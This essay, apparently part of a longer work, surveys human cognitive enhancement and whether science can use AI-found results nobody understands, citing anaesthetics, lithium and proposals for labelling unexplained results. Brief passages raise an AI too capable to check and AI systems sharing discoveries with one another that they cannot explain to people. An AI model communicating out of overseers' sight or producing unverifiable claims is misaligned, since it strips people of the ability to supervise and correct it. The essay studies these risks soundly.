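Each researcher can relate only about four things at once and has only one working life to learn in. Adding colleagues helps when a problem divides into parts, as the design of a gravitational-wave detector does. But if explaining a result requires someone to see how ten things depend on one another, ten specialists who each know one of them cannot explain it by pooling what they know. Another specialist would help only by finding a concept that reduces the ten things to three or four.

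## Cognitive enhancement: drugs, brain implants, genetics and emulation

Some people would rather raise these limits than find ways around them. Cognitive enhancement means improving a person's mental abilities with drugs, devices, genetic changes or other interventions on the body or brain. *Cognitive Enhancement* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2009) surveyed the methods and their ethical and legal problems. The most ambitious proposals since then have come from people who worry about AI.

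Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2024), in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, wants to create many people whose mental abilities are seven standard deviations above average. Only about one person in a trillion would be that able by chance, and roughly a hundred billion people have ever lived. He thinks making advanced AI safe requires solving philosophical problems that nobody alive can solve in the few decades available.

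Elon Musk wants ordinary people to use brain implants to keep up with AI. Fortune (2024) reports his prediction that AI will get bored waiting for people, who communicate at a few bits per second. "It's like talking to a tree," he said. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he says the long-term aim of Neuralink, his implant company, is symbiosis between people and AI.

### Smarter people before stronger AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want governments to halt the development of advanced AI, and want more research on making people smarter in the meantime. They are concerned about the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting an AI that is far more capable than humans to pursue goals that are good for people.

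*Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement, argues that the problem has a solution, but that today's researchers are nowhere near it and could easily believe they had found it when they had not. Alchemists were often wrongly sure they knew how to make gold, and humanity survived their mistakes, but a mistake about superintelligence could kill everyone. Researchers could not safely rely on an AI system for the solution, because a system clever enough to find it would already be dangerous and they could not check its answer. People somewhat smarter than Albert Einstein or John von Neumann might notice when they were fooling themselves. They would also have ordinary human motives, which nobody knows how to give to a machine.

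Much of this argument is about the illusion of understanding, and it assumes that cleverer people are less prone to it. Richard West and colleagues (2012) cast some doubt on this, finding that people who did well on cognitive tests were just as likely as others to think themselves less biased than everyone else. But their participants were nowhere near Einstein's level, so the result does not rule out an improvement at much higher levels of intelligence.

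Yudkowsky and Soares insist that the halt has to come first, because enhanced researchers might need decades to solve the problem and could not do it during a race. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* compares Musk's hope of keeping up with AI to trying, in 1908, to build cyborg horses that could outrun the Model T. Such a horse is possible in principle, but the car would be ready long before it.

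### Drugs and brain stimulation

Drugs are the quickest route to cognitive enhancement because they act within hours. Modafinil treats narcolepsy, and methylphenidate treats attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Both increase the effect of dopamine, a chemical brain cells use to signal one another. Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled trials in which healthy, rested adults took a single dose of one of these drugs or a placebo. Modafinil raised test performance by 0.12 standard deviations on average, and methylphenidate by 0.21. Methylphenidate had its largest effect, 0.43, on recall. On the IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, the average gains would be about 2 and 3 points, and they would last only until the drug wore off.

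These trials mostly used simple tests of memory and attention. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 people the harder task of choosing the most valuable set of items that fit within a weight limit. On modafinil, methylphenidate or a related stimulant, participants spent longer and tried more combinations than on a placebo, but chose less valuable sets. People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs. The drugs seem to have increased effort rather than insight. They can also cause insomnia and raise the heart rate, and some people misuse stimulants.

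Benson-Tilsen suggests a general reason for such small gains, known as Algernon's law after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story about an intelligence experiment. If a simple change made people cleverer without drawbacks, evolution would probably have made it already. The law has exceptions. For example, a change that required more food than our ancestors could easily get might be practical where food is plentiful. But the law is a reason to expect side effects from any easy method.

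Brain stimulation passes a weak electric current through the scalp to change how readily brain cells fire. Jared Horvath and colleagues (2015) pooled studies in which healthy people received a single session of direct current, and found no reliable effect on cognition. Results are better for alternating current, which researchers can match to the brain's own rhythms. Shrey Grover and colleagues (2022) stimulated people aged 65 to 88 for 20 minutes a day on four days, and their memory for lists of words improved for at least a month. In 2023 Grover's group pooled about a hundred studies and found modest to moderate gains. But those studies used many different frequencies, brain areas and tasks, so a number theorist could not use the average to choose a reliable treatment.

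Stimulation may also improve one ability at the expense of another. In a small 2013 experiment, Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh taught people made-up symbols for numbers. Stimulating one part of the brain helped them learn the symbols but made their use of the symbols less automatic, and stimulating another part did the reverse.

### Implants and the speed of behaviour

A brain implant records the activity of nerve cells while a person tries to move or speak, and software translates it into words or cursor movements. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) followed a paralysed man with 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. Over nearly two years he used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours, wrote almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job.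 In tests where he read sentences from a screen, the software got more than 99 per cent of the words right. In daily use, just over half of his sentences came out exactly right the first time.

Other people have typed by imagining finger movements. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) gives a top speed of 22 words a minute, with 1.6 per cent of the words wrong. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* lists earlier records of 62 and 78 words a minute for decoding speech, compared with 36 for typing on a phone and 160 for conversation.

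The man in Card and colleagues' study controlled a cursor at 2.9 bits per second. Neuralink claims a record of 11.32, according to *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (2026). Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* reports that the company's figure for an able-bodied person using a mouse is 8 to 10. These implants can be life-changing for someone who is paralysed, but a healthy scientist would have to undergo brain surgery, with a risk of bleeding and infection, to control a cursor about as well as she already can with a mouse.

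Her hands may not be what limits her. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. By the same calculation, 56 words a minute is about 4.7 bits per second.

They also look at blindfold Rubik's cube competitions, which separate perception from movement. A player studies a scrambled cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record-holder memorised his in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 65/5.5, or about 12 bits per second. Taking away the hand movements barely changed the rate. Estimates for other activities run from about 5 to 50 bits per second, so 10 is only a rough figure, but the eye's light-sensitive cells can take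 in more than a billion bits per second.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why extra electrodes might not help much. An implant can record a huge amount of brain activity, but software can decode only part of it, and only some of that part is what the person means to say. For example, a word may become active in the brain merely because the person considered and rejected it. The difference between what software decodes and what someone means to say can be large. *Clinical Study*, from Paradromics, another implant company, reports more than 200 bits per second, but the test measured how well software could identify sounds from the brain activity of sheep, not how much the sheep were trying to communicate. Jiang accepts that people may have a faster stream of thought that existing tests miss, so the limit is not certain.

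Getting information into the brain is even less of a problem. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that screens already do it well. If Michael Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the Riemann proof has about 400 words a page, someone could read it in about seven hours. An implant that delivered the text instantly would save those seven hours, but not the months of work needed to see how the argument fits together. To deliver the understanding itself, engineers would have to know how the reader's brain stores beliefs and concepts, and connect new ones to those already there, which nobody knows how to do.

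The neuroscientist Mijail Serruya makes a similar argument from evolution. *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck* points out that bonobos have much the same eyes and ears as people and take in information at about the same rate. The two species differ in what their brains do with that information.

An implant might help more if it changed what happens inside the brain. Benson-Tilsen suggests adding artificial connections between distant brain areas, or between two people's brains. He estimates that a large effect within one brain would take more than a million connections, while current implants have fewer than ten thousand. He also says that electrodes now kill more nerve cells than they record. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) describes one participant who has already used his implant to give commands to Grok, an AI agent.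 This may make the agent easier to use, but he still gets its answers the same way as everyone else.

### Choosing among embryos

Genetic methods start before birth. Thousands of DNA variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence test scores, and researchers add up these effects to get a polygenic score. A couple having in vitro fertilisation could test several embryos and implant the one with the highest score.

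The expected gain depends on how much the embryos differ and how well the score predicts. Brothers and sisters differ only in which half of each parent's DNA they inherited, so their scores have half the variance found in the whole population. If the score predicts a share R² of the differences in IQ, then

expected gain = c × 15 × √(R²/2),

where c is how far the best of several random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. Benson-Tilsen cites a score with an R² of about 12 per cent, which gives the middle row here:

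| Share of IQ differences predicted | Gain from the best of 5 embryos | Gain from the best of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 2.8 points | 3.6 points |
| 12 per cent | 4.3 points | 5.7 points |
| 50 per cent | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014) calculated a gain of 11.5 points for the best of ten, while Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) put the realistic gain at about 2.5. The estimates differ mainly because the two teams assumed different levels of accuracy. Shulman and Bostrom considered a very good predictor, and their figure matches the bottom row. Karavani and colleagues used the predictors of 2019, which belong near the top.

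Even the middle row probably overstates the gains. Part of a score's predictive power comes from differences between families, such as money and schooling, which don't help in choosing between siblings. The gains are also averages. When Karavani and colleagues checked scores for height in 28 large families, the child with the highest score in a family was usually not the tallest.

Choosing from more embryos helps surprisingly little, because the best of a hundred is only about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Shulman and Bostrom thought embryo selection would become important if scientists could grow eggs and sperm from embryos' stem cells and repeat the selection over several generations in the laboratory. They calculated that five rounds of choosing one in ten could add as much as 65 IQ points. Scientists have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but have not done this with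 humans.

### Editing genes and emulating brains

Benson-Tilsen considers this kind of genetic engineering the most promising route. He estimates that ten standard deviations of selection on a genetic score that predicts 12 per cent of the variation in IQ would raise IQ by about 50 points. This assumes that the effects of genetic variants, which researchers measured in ordinary people, would still add up in someone with far more of those variants than anyone has ever had. He says the main bottleneck is an earlier step, setting the chemical marks that control which of a cell's genes are active. Nobody fully understands how to set them so that an engineered cell grows into a healthy child.

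Gene editing changes DNA directly. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare liver disease using an editor designed to correct the single faulty letter in his DNA. Raising intelligence noticeably would take hundreds of changes, and researchers would need to know which variants affect intelligence and which merely sit next to the ones that do. Editing an adult would be harder still, because the editor has to reach billions of brain cells and can damage their DNA. An adult's brain has also finished much of its development. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for adults is a gain of two or three standard deviations, but nobody has yet shown any gain.

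Whole-brain emulation would copy a person's brain into a computer. Engineers could then run the copy faster, duplicate it or try to improve it. In 2024 scientists published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. In 2025 another project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, about a millionth of the volume of a human brain.

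A wiring diagram is also not enough to emulate a brain because, as Benson-Tilsen notes, scientists know something about what happens in a nerve cell within a second but very little about the slower changes that thinking and learning depend on. A partly successful emulation might have distorted values or help someone build a dangerous AI. In the comments on his overview, one reader cites a prediction market that put the chance of brain emulation by 2039 at 48 per cent, and another replies that such markets are weak evidence about anything more than a year away.

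### Whether enhancement could come in time

A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* points out that an embryo selected today would not become a working researcher for 20 to 25 years. Methods that work on adults would be quicker, but Benson-Tilsen expects that someone who suddenly became two standard deviations smarter would still need about ten years to master a new field. An emulated mathematician could start work at once, but only after scientists had worked out how to emulate a human brain.

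AI has been improving much faster. METR, which tests AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and more recently about every four months. Even at the slower rate, it would grow about 26-fold between the choice of an embryo and the child's second birthday. Nobody can sensibly extend that trend to when the child might finish a doctorate, but AI would still easily outpace embryo selection.

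Benson-Tilsen replies in *FAQ Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help* that people are too confident that superhuman AI will arrive soon. He argues that machines still need far more examples than people do and are poor at forming new concepts. The point about concepts looks weaker now that Claude has suggested the long chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof. But he is right that if everybody assumes there is no time for reprogenetics, nobody will start work on it, and it will be just as far away in ten years.

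Delay may matter less for understanding than for safety. A researcher born in 2027 would be too young to stop an accident in 2035, but she could later study a theorem that a machine proved before she was born, though she would have a lot to read.

### From a higher score to understanding a theory

Test scores predict scientific achievement, even among very able people. David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and colleagues followed people who had scored in the top 1 per cent on mathematics tests at about age 13. Decades later, the top quarter of this group were more likely than the bottom quarter to have published scientific papers or obtained patents. So a method that raised the underlying ability would probably produce better scientists.

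An enhancement might raise test scores without raising the ability they are meant to measure. People who practise memory exercises get much better at them, but Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues (2016) found no convincing evidence that this improves their reasoning. Average IQ scores also rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, without an obvious surge in the number of exceptional scientists. *FAQ Why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* says a key challenge is having good reason to think that a method raises general intelligence at all.

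A real gain in intelligence would help with some obstacles to understanding more than others. A more intelligent reader might find the main idea in a badly written proof sooner, or invent a concept that everyone else lacked. She could also relate more things at once, but the benefit might be small. If a machine's prediction depended on twelve two-valued variables in a way that nobody could simplify, she would face 4,096 combinations, and relating five variables at once instead of four would hardly help. Greater intelligence also would not let her read a proof too long to fit in the universe.

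Researchers could test directly whether enhancement improves understanding, at least for drugs. They could give a drug or a placebo to graduate students studying the same unfamiliar proof, then ask them to find planted mistakes and say which assumptions the proof doesn't need. Trials that measure only simple memory and attention do not answer this question.

Enhanced people might understand a theory but be unable to explain it to anyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares are optimistic on this point, and *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* notes that people can usually follow one another's reasoning. That is true within the present range of human ability, though many students have failed to follow a brilliant lecturer, and seven standard deviations is far outside that range.

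### Fairness, consent and safety

Rich people would probably get most enhancements first. In 2024 The Guardian reported that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was offering to help couples rank up to 100 embryos for as much as $50,000, and claimed gains of more than six IQ points. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's overview wrote that the listed methods terrified them because they would widen the gap between the haves and the have-nots. Everyone would benefit from a cure that an enhanced scientist discovered, but that wouldn't answer the objection unless governments also paid for enhancement, as they pay for schools. An advantage passed on through genes would also be harder to reverse than an unfair tax.

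Adults can refuse a drug or an implant, although refusing might put them at a disadvantage at work. Genetic engineering is done before the child can consent. Defenders of embryo selection reply that it does not alter anyone, because choosing another embryo would have produced a different child, and that parents make many other decisions that shape their children's lives. The first argument does not apply to editing, which changes a particular embryo. Neither argument helps much if people create a child to solve the alignment problem and she grows up wanting to do something else.

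Genetic methods are also slow to correct. *SFF's HSEE grant round human intelligence amplification* acknowledges that they are harder to improve by trial and error than engineering methods. Many variants affect more than one trait, and some of those linked to longer education are also linked to bipolar disorder and autism. Parents could select against known diseases at the same time, which Benson-Tilsen counts as a benefit in its own right. But nobody could be sure of the effects of an extreme combination of variants until the children had grown up.

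Another commenter objects that enhancement has its own alignment problem, because someone who became far more intelligent might not keep her original values. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that moderately enhanced people would still have human brains and emotions, and they recommend starting with visibly kind people and going slowly. They accept that a small group of unusually clever people might try to seize power. Benson-Tilsen, who has written about both sides of the question, says in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that he might talk himself out of working on enhancement.

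## Using results that nobody understands

However good tools, teaching and brains become, people will want to use some machine results before anyone can explain them. They already rely on much that they personally can't explain. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a physics paper with 99 authors about short-lived particles. About 50 physicists collected the data, and five groups then searched more than two million pictures and found 47 cases. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues arrived at a particular number in the paper. All 99 were experimenters, so none could have revised the theory if the results had required it.

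Hardwig argues that a person can reasonably believe a claim if she has good reason to think someone else has evidence for it, even if she could not follow that evidence herself. But her trust adds nothing to the evidence, so a chain of people who each trust the next has to end with someone who has the evidence.

For a verified result, the chain does end with someone who has evidence. The doctors who ran a trial have evidence that the drug works, and anyone who runs a proof through Lean has evidence that the theorem is true. But as Heidari and Mohseni point out, if nobody understands the result, there is nobody to ask *why* it holds.

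They accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge, and that scientists have lost understanding before, since few could do by hand what their statistical software does. But other people, such as the software's designers, still understand those calculations. An AI system can take over a task and leave nobody who understands how the task is done. It can also take over the checking that would have exposed its mistakes.

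### Ether and lithium

William Morton demonstrated surgery under ether in 1846. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Charles Overton found that anaesthetics that dissolve more easily in fat are more potent, and concluded that they work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984, Nicholas Franks and Bill Lieb found the same pattern with a firefly protein that contains no fat, so the pattern did not show that membranes were the target. *Touch, light, wounding*, a review of how anaesthetics affect plants, says that the mechanism is still unclear. Researchers know more about some drugs than others. According to *Serotonin and beyond*, propofol acts mainly on one type of receptor, while the action of inhaled anaesthetics remains partly unexplained.

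More than 300 million people a year have a general anaesthetic, according to *Windows to Consciousness*. Doctors can manage without a full theory of how the drugs work because the effects appear within minutes and wear off, and an anaesthetist can watch the patient and adjust the dose. A doubtful theory about membranes did little harm because nobody needed it to choose a dose. A better theory would still help researchers design safer anaesthetics and match them to individual patients.

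Lithium has a worse history, which Belmaker (2025), in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, calls a comedy of errors. The psychiatrist John Cade tried it for mania because of a false theory about uric acid. He had also seen that it calmed rodents, but the injections caused painful ulcers, which would make any animal move less. Cardiologists recommended lithium chloride to heart patients as a substitute for table salt, and a wave of deaths from lithium poisoning followed. These patients were cutting down on sodium, and the kidneys retain more lithium when the body is short of it. Mogens Schou later found that doctors could give lithium safely if they measured its level in the blood and kept it within a range established by experience.

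*The Mechanisms of Lithium Action* (Sakrajda and Rybakowski, 2025) reports that researchers still do not fully understand how lithium treats bipolar disorder. But doctors do know how the kidneys handle it, and that knowledge is what prevents deaths. When people use a result before anyone understands it, finding out when it does harm may be more urgent than finding out why it works.

### Intellectual debt

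The legal scholar Zittrain (2022), in *Intellectual Debt*, compares using an unexplained answer to taking out a loan, because people get the benefit at once and put off the work of explaining it. Aspirin, for example, went on sale at the end of the nineteenth century, but scientists did not explain how it works until late in the twentieth. Zittrain does not object to using unexplained answers, but he worries that machine learning lets people do so in many fields at once.

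One unexplained result may be harmless, but several can interact. Ten unexplained drugs make 45 possible pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Nobody can test every pair in every kind of patient, so doctors use what they know about how the drugs work to decide which pairs to worry about. Without that knowledge, they may discover a bad combination only when patients fall ill.

Even simple rules can interact badly. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were each asking more than $1.7 million for a book about flies. Every day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.27059 times the first's. Each round multiplied the prices by about 1.27, which would take a $50 book past $1.7 million in 44 rounds. Eisen could work this out because each rule was a single multiplication. If two trained networks had set the prices, he would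 have seen the prices rise without being able to tell why.

Zittrain wants society to keep a balance sheet of where it relies on unexplained answers. The balance sheet would not explain those answers, but people would know where to look when something went wrong.

### The case against insisting on understanding

In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, the physicist Schwartz (2022) thinks the wish to understand AI's conclusions reflects a human-centred bias. His premise is that human intelligence is just one point on a long scale. Our ancestors' brains took about ten million years to triple in size, while language models were growing about tenfold a year.

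Schwartz next argues that machines understand data differently from people. Neural networks identify top quarks, which are unstable particles, from their debris better than methods designed by physicists do. Physicists can extract a few readable quantities from a network, but Schwartz says the full network always does better than those quantities alone, and he expects the gap to widen. He also argues that physicists value symmetry because it makes physics easier for people to follow, and that machines may have more powerful concepts that we could never grasp. He concludes that we shouldn't expect machines to explain everything to us, just as we shouldn't expect to teach calculus to a cat.

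The growth of the models shows little about whether people can understand their results, because an enormous network can produce a result with a short explanation. The top-quark example is better evidence, but the network's advantage might come from many small corrections rather than one deep idea. If quantities that physicists understand identified 90 particles out of 100 and the network identified 95, physicists would still understand most of what was going on. Machines may have concepts that people can't understand, but nobody has yet produced a clear example.

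Even if Schwartz is right on every point, showing that people cannot understand some results does not show that they lose nothing by it. Unlike cats, people have to make decisions such as whether a bridge is safe.

Shalyt and colleagues suggest that AI systems might make discoveries in new kinds of mathematics that they can share with one another but not explain to people, so that trying to understand them would only slow progress. They don't think this justifies giving up on explicit theories, because models that only predict are harder to supervise. They also point out that people might not be able to tell when such a system had discovered something important.

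Carter expects AI scientists to do better without human partners, as chess programs now do, but wants people to build systems for explaining the results. He goes too far in claiming that nobody can use a discovery that nobody can interpret. Doctors have prescribed the diabetes drug metformin, his own example, for decades without fully knowing how it works. People need to know what was discovered before they can use it, but not always why it is true.

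### Heidari and Mohseni's case for understanding

Heidari and Mohseni assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the main tasks of science. They still think human understanding is an essential aim of science. They value it for its own sake, and also because people who don't understand what they rely on can't notice or correct its failures. A system that has been accurate so far may go wrong on new kinds of problems, so people need a way to check it that doesn't depend entirely on the system. Their last reason is political. People can't contest what they don't understand, and a society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue.

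The political reason goes too far if it requires people to know every mechanism. Voters can decide whether hospitals should offer anaesthesia if they know what it does and how often it goes wrong. But somebody has to be able to work out the consequences, and for a new result that may take a lot of understanding.

Heidari and Mohseni derive from these reasons a two-part test for handing a research task to AI. The first part, *human understanding*, requires that the scientific community can still independently understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and keeps the skills to do so. The second, *human direction*, requires that accountable people decide which questions matter and what the findings mean. They say that even an AI that could predict an election perfectly should not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from people deliberating and voting.

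The result of the test depends on the field. In a review of a well-organised literature, AI can find and screen the papers, because most of the understanding comes from putting their findings together. In ethnography, the researcher's relationship with the people she studies is the method, so replacing her with an AI system would change the research itself.

For discoveries, the understanding part is hard to apply in advance. When Alpöge and Claude started on the Riemann hypothesis, nobody could have known whether people would be able to explain the proof. Heidari and Mohseni deal with this by letting people use such results while keeping a record of which ones nobody understands. They propose four rules:

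- **Labelling.** A paper that reports a result found by AI states whether any person can explain why it holds.
- **Dependence.** An argument that relies on a result nobody understands says so.
- **Building understanding.** Explaining a verified result counts as research, which funders pay for and universities credit.
- **Priority.** Researchers first explain results whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, that many other results depend on, or that affect decisions about what science should pursue and what its findings mean for people.

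### The cost in lives, and AI as a colleague

Suppose AI designs a drug that cuts a disease's death rate from 8 to 6 per cent, and a million people a year need it. The drug would save 20,000 lives a year, so 100,000 more people would die if doctors waited five years for an explanation. Heidari and Mohseni agree that doctors should not wait. They want researchers to look for the explanation while patients take the drug.

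This answers the most serious form of the objection, but money spent on explaining the drug can't also pay for finding the next one. Heidari and Mohseni admit this and say their three reasons justify the cost. But a funder can't use those reasons to decide how much to spend. The priority rule helps more, because it directs the money to explanations likely to prevent harm.

Some research may be too urgent to wait for people to follow it. In such cases, Heidari and Mohseni would let AI carry out and interpret the whole investigation on four conditions: the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their legitimate representatives agree through a democratic process, researchers disclose what they have done, and explaining the results afterwards is a priority. People must also keep control of the aims. A vote could take too long during an epidemic, so governments would probably have to decide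 in advance who may invoke the exception and for how long.

Another objection is that AI systems could join the scientific community, so that what they understood would count as part of the community's understanding. Heidari and Mohseni reply that this still would not be *human* understanding. That is true, but it only repeats their principle, which someone like Schwartz, who sees nothing special about human minds, has no reason to accept.

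Heidari and Mohseni also point out that AI systems do not currently answer for their claims as scientists do, and that people cannot yet independently confirm whether the systems are reliable or what their aims are. These are better reasons to keep people who understand the work, but they might not last. Heidari and Mohseni accept that the practical reason for understanding would be weaker if people could confirm that AI systems shared their aims. The case would then rest mainly on self-government and the value of understanding for its own sake.

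### A drug with no known mechanism

The rules would change little about how doctors use the drug that saves 20,000 lives a year. Drug labels already disclose when nobody knows how a drug works. The American leaflet for modafinil, for example, states that how it keeps people awake is unknown. The dependence rule would matter more to researchers, who would have to disclose when they had based the design of a second drug on a guess about how the first one worked.

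Suppose 2,000 people took the drug in trials and none had liver failure. The true risk could still be as high as about 3 in 2,000, because at that rate there is a 5 per cent chance of seeing no cases. Among a million patients, that would be 1,500 cases. The drug would still be worth using, but studying its safety would deserve high priority. As the history of lithium suggests, researchers could start with how the body clears the drug and which organs it affects, and leave the complete mechanism until later. If they learned that the drug blocked an enzyme the liver needs, doctors could avoid giving it to people with liver disease or to people taking other drugs that block the same enzyme.

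### A theorem that others depend on

A theorem cannot have side effects of this kind. Anything correctly deduced from true theorems is also true, even if nobody understands any of them. If Lean has checked a proof, the main remaining danger is that the theorem was misstated.

When nobody understands a proof, mathematicians lose the ability to adapt the theorem. Suppose a machine has proved a theorem about smooth curves, and an engineer needs it for a curve with one sharp corner. If she understood the proof, she could look for the step that uses smoothness and check whether it still works with a corner. Otherwise she has to ask the machine for a new proof, and if it fails to find one, she still doesn't know whether the corner is the reason.

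The dependence rule could also produce too many warnings. If 20 papers use the theorem, 20 more use each of those, and 20 more use each of those, then 8,000 papers at the last step depend on a theorem nobody understands. People may still understand the arguments in those papers. Number theorists have long proved results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they could explain why those results followed from it without being able to prove it. A useful warning would identify the theorem nobody can explain and show that people understand the steps from there. Explaining that one theorem would remove the need for all 8,000 warnings, which is a good reason to explain it first.

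Mathematicians can sometimes come to understand a machine's result quickly. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. CMS Notes' *After Leiden* (2026) describes how people verified and simplified the counterexample, and traced its ideas to earlier work by Ellenberg, Venkatesh and others that the model had not credited. Mathematicians who want to use those ideas elsewhere now know which earlier work to read.

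### Chiang's interpreters

In *Catching crumbs from the table*, the story that Krenn and Champion mention, Chiang (2000) imagines a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. Metahumans, people whose brains were altered by gene therapy before birth, now make all the discoveries and share them directly from mind to mind. Even the most brilliant ordinary scientists find translations of metahuman findings baffling. Ordinary scientists instead decipher old metahuman publications, take devices apart to learn how they work, and study metahuman laboratories from a distance.

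Critics in the story compare this to Native Americans researching bronze when they could already get steel tools from Europe. The journal's editor replies that people are not competing with metahumans, and that interpretation adds to human knowledge just as original research did. People might also notice uses that metahumans overlook. For example, metahumans might never think to look for a treatment that would gradually raise ordinary people to their level, because they don't need one.

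The story tests how much of the case for understanding remains when the practical dangers are gone. Metahuman science works, ordinary people benefit from it, and they are in no danger of dying out. A reader who still thinks the scientists have lost something must value understanding for its own sake, or want people to have a say in what science is for. The editor's example of the treatment shows that these two reasons are hard to separate, because people could ask metahumans to develop it only if they understood enough to suspect that it was possible.

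4gravitons' *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020) describes Chiang's imagined future as oddly familiar. The mathematicians now writing guides to the Riemann proof are also interpreting work that no person fully understands. But they can ask Claude to rewrite the proof and use Lean to check the new version, whereas Chiang's scientists have only poor translations.
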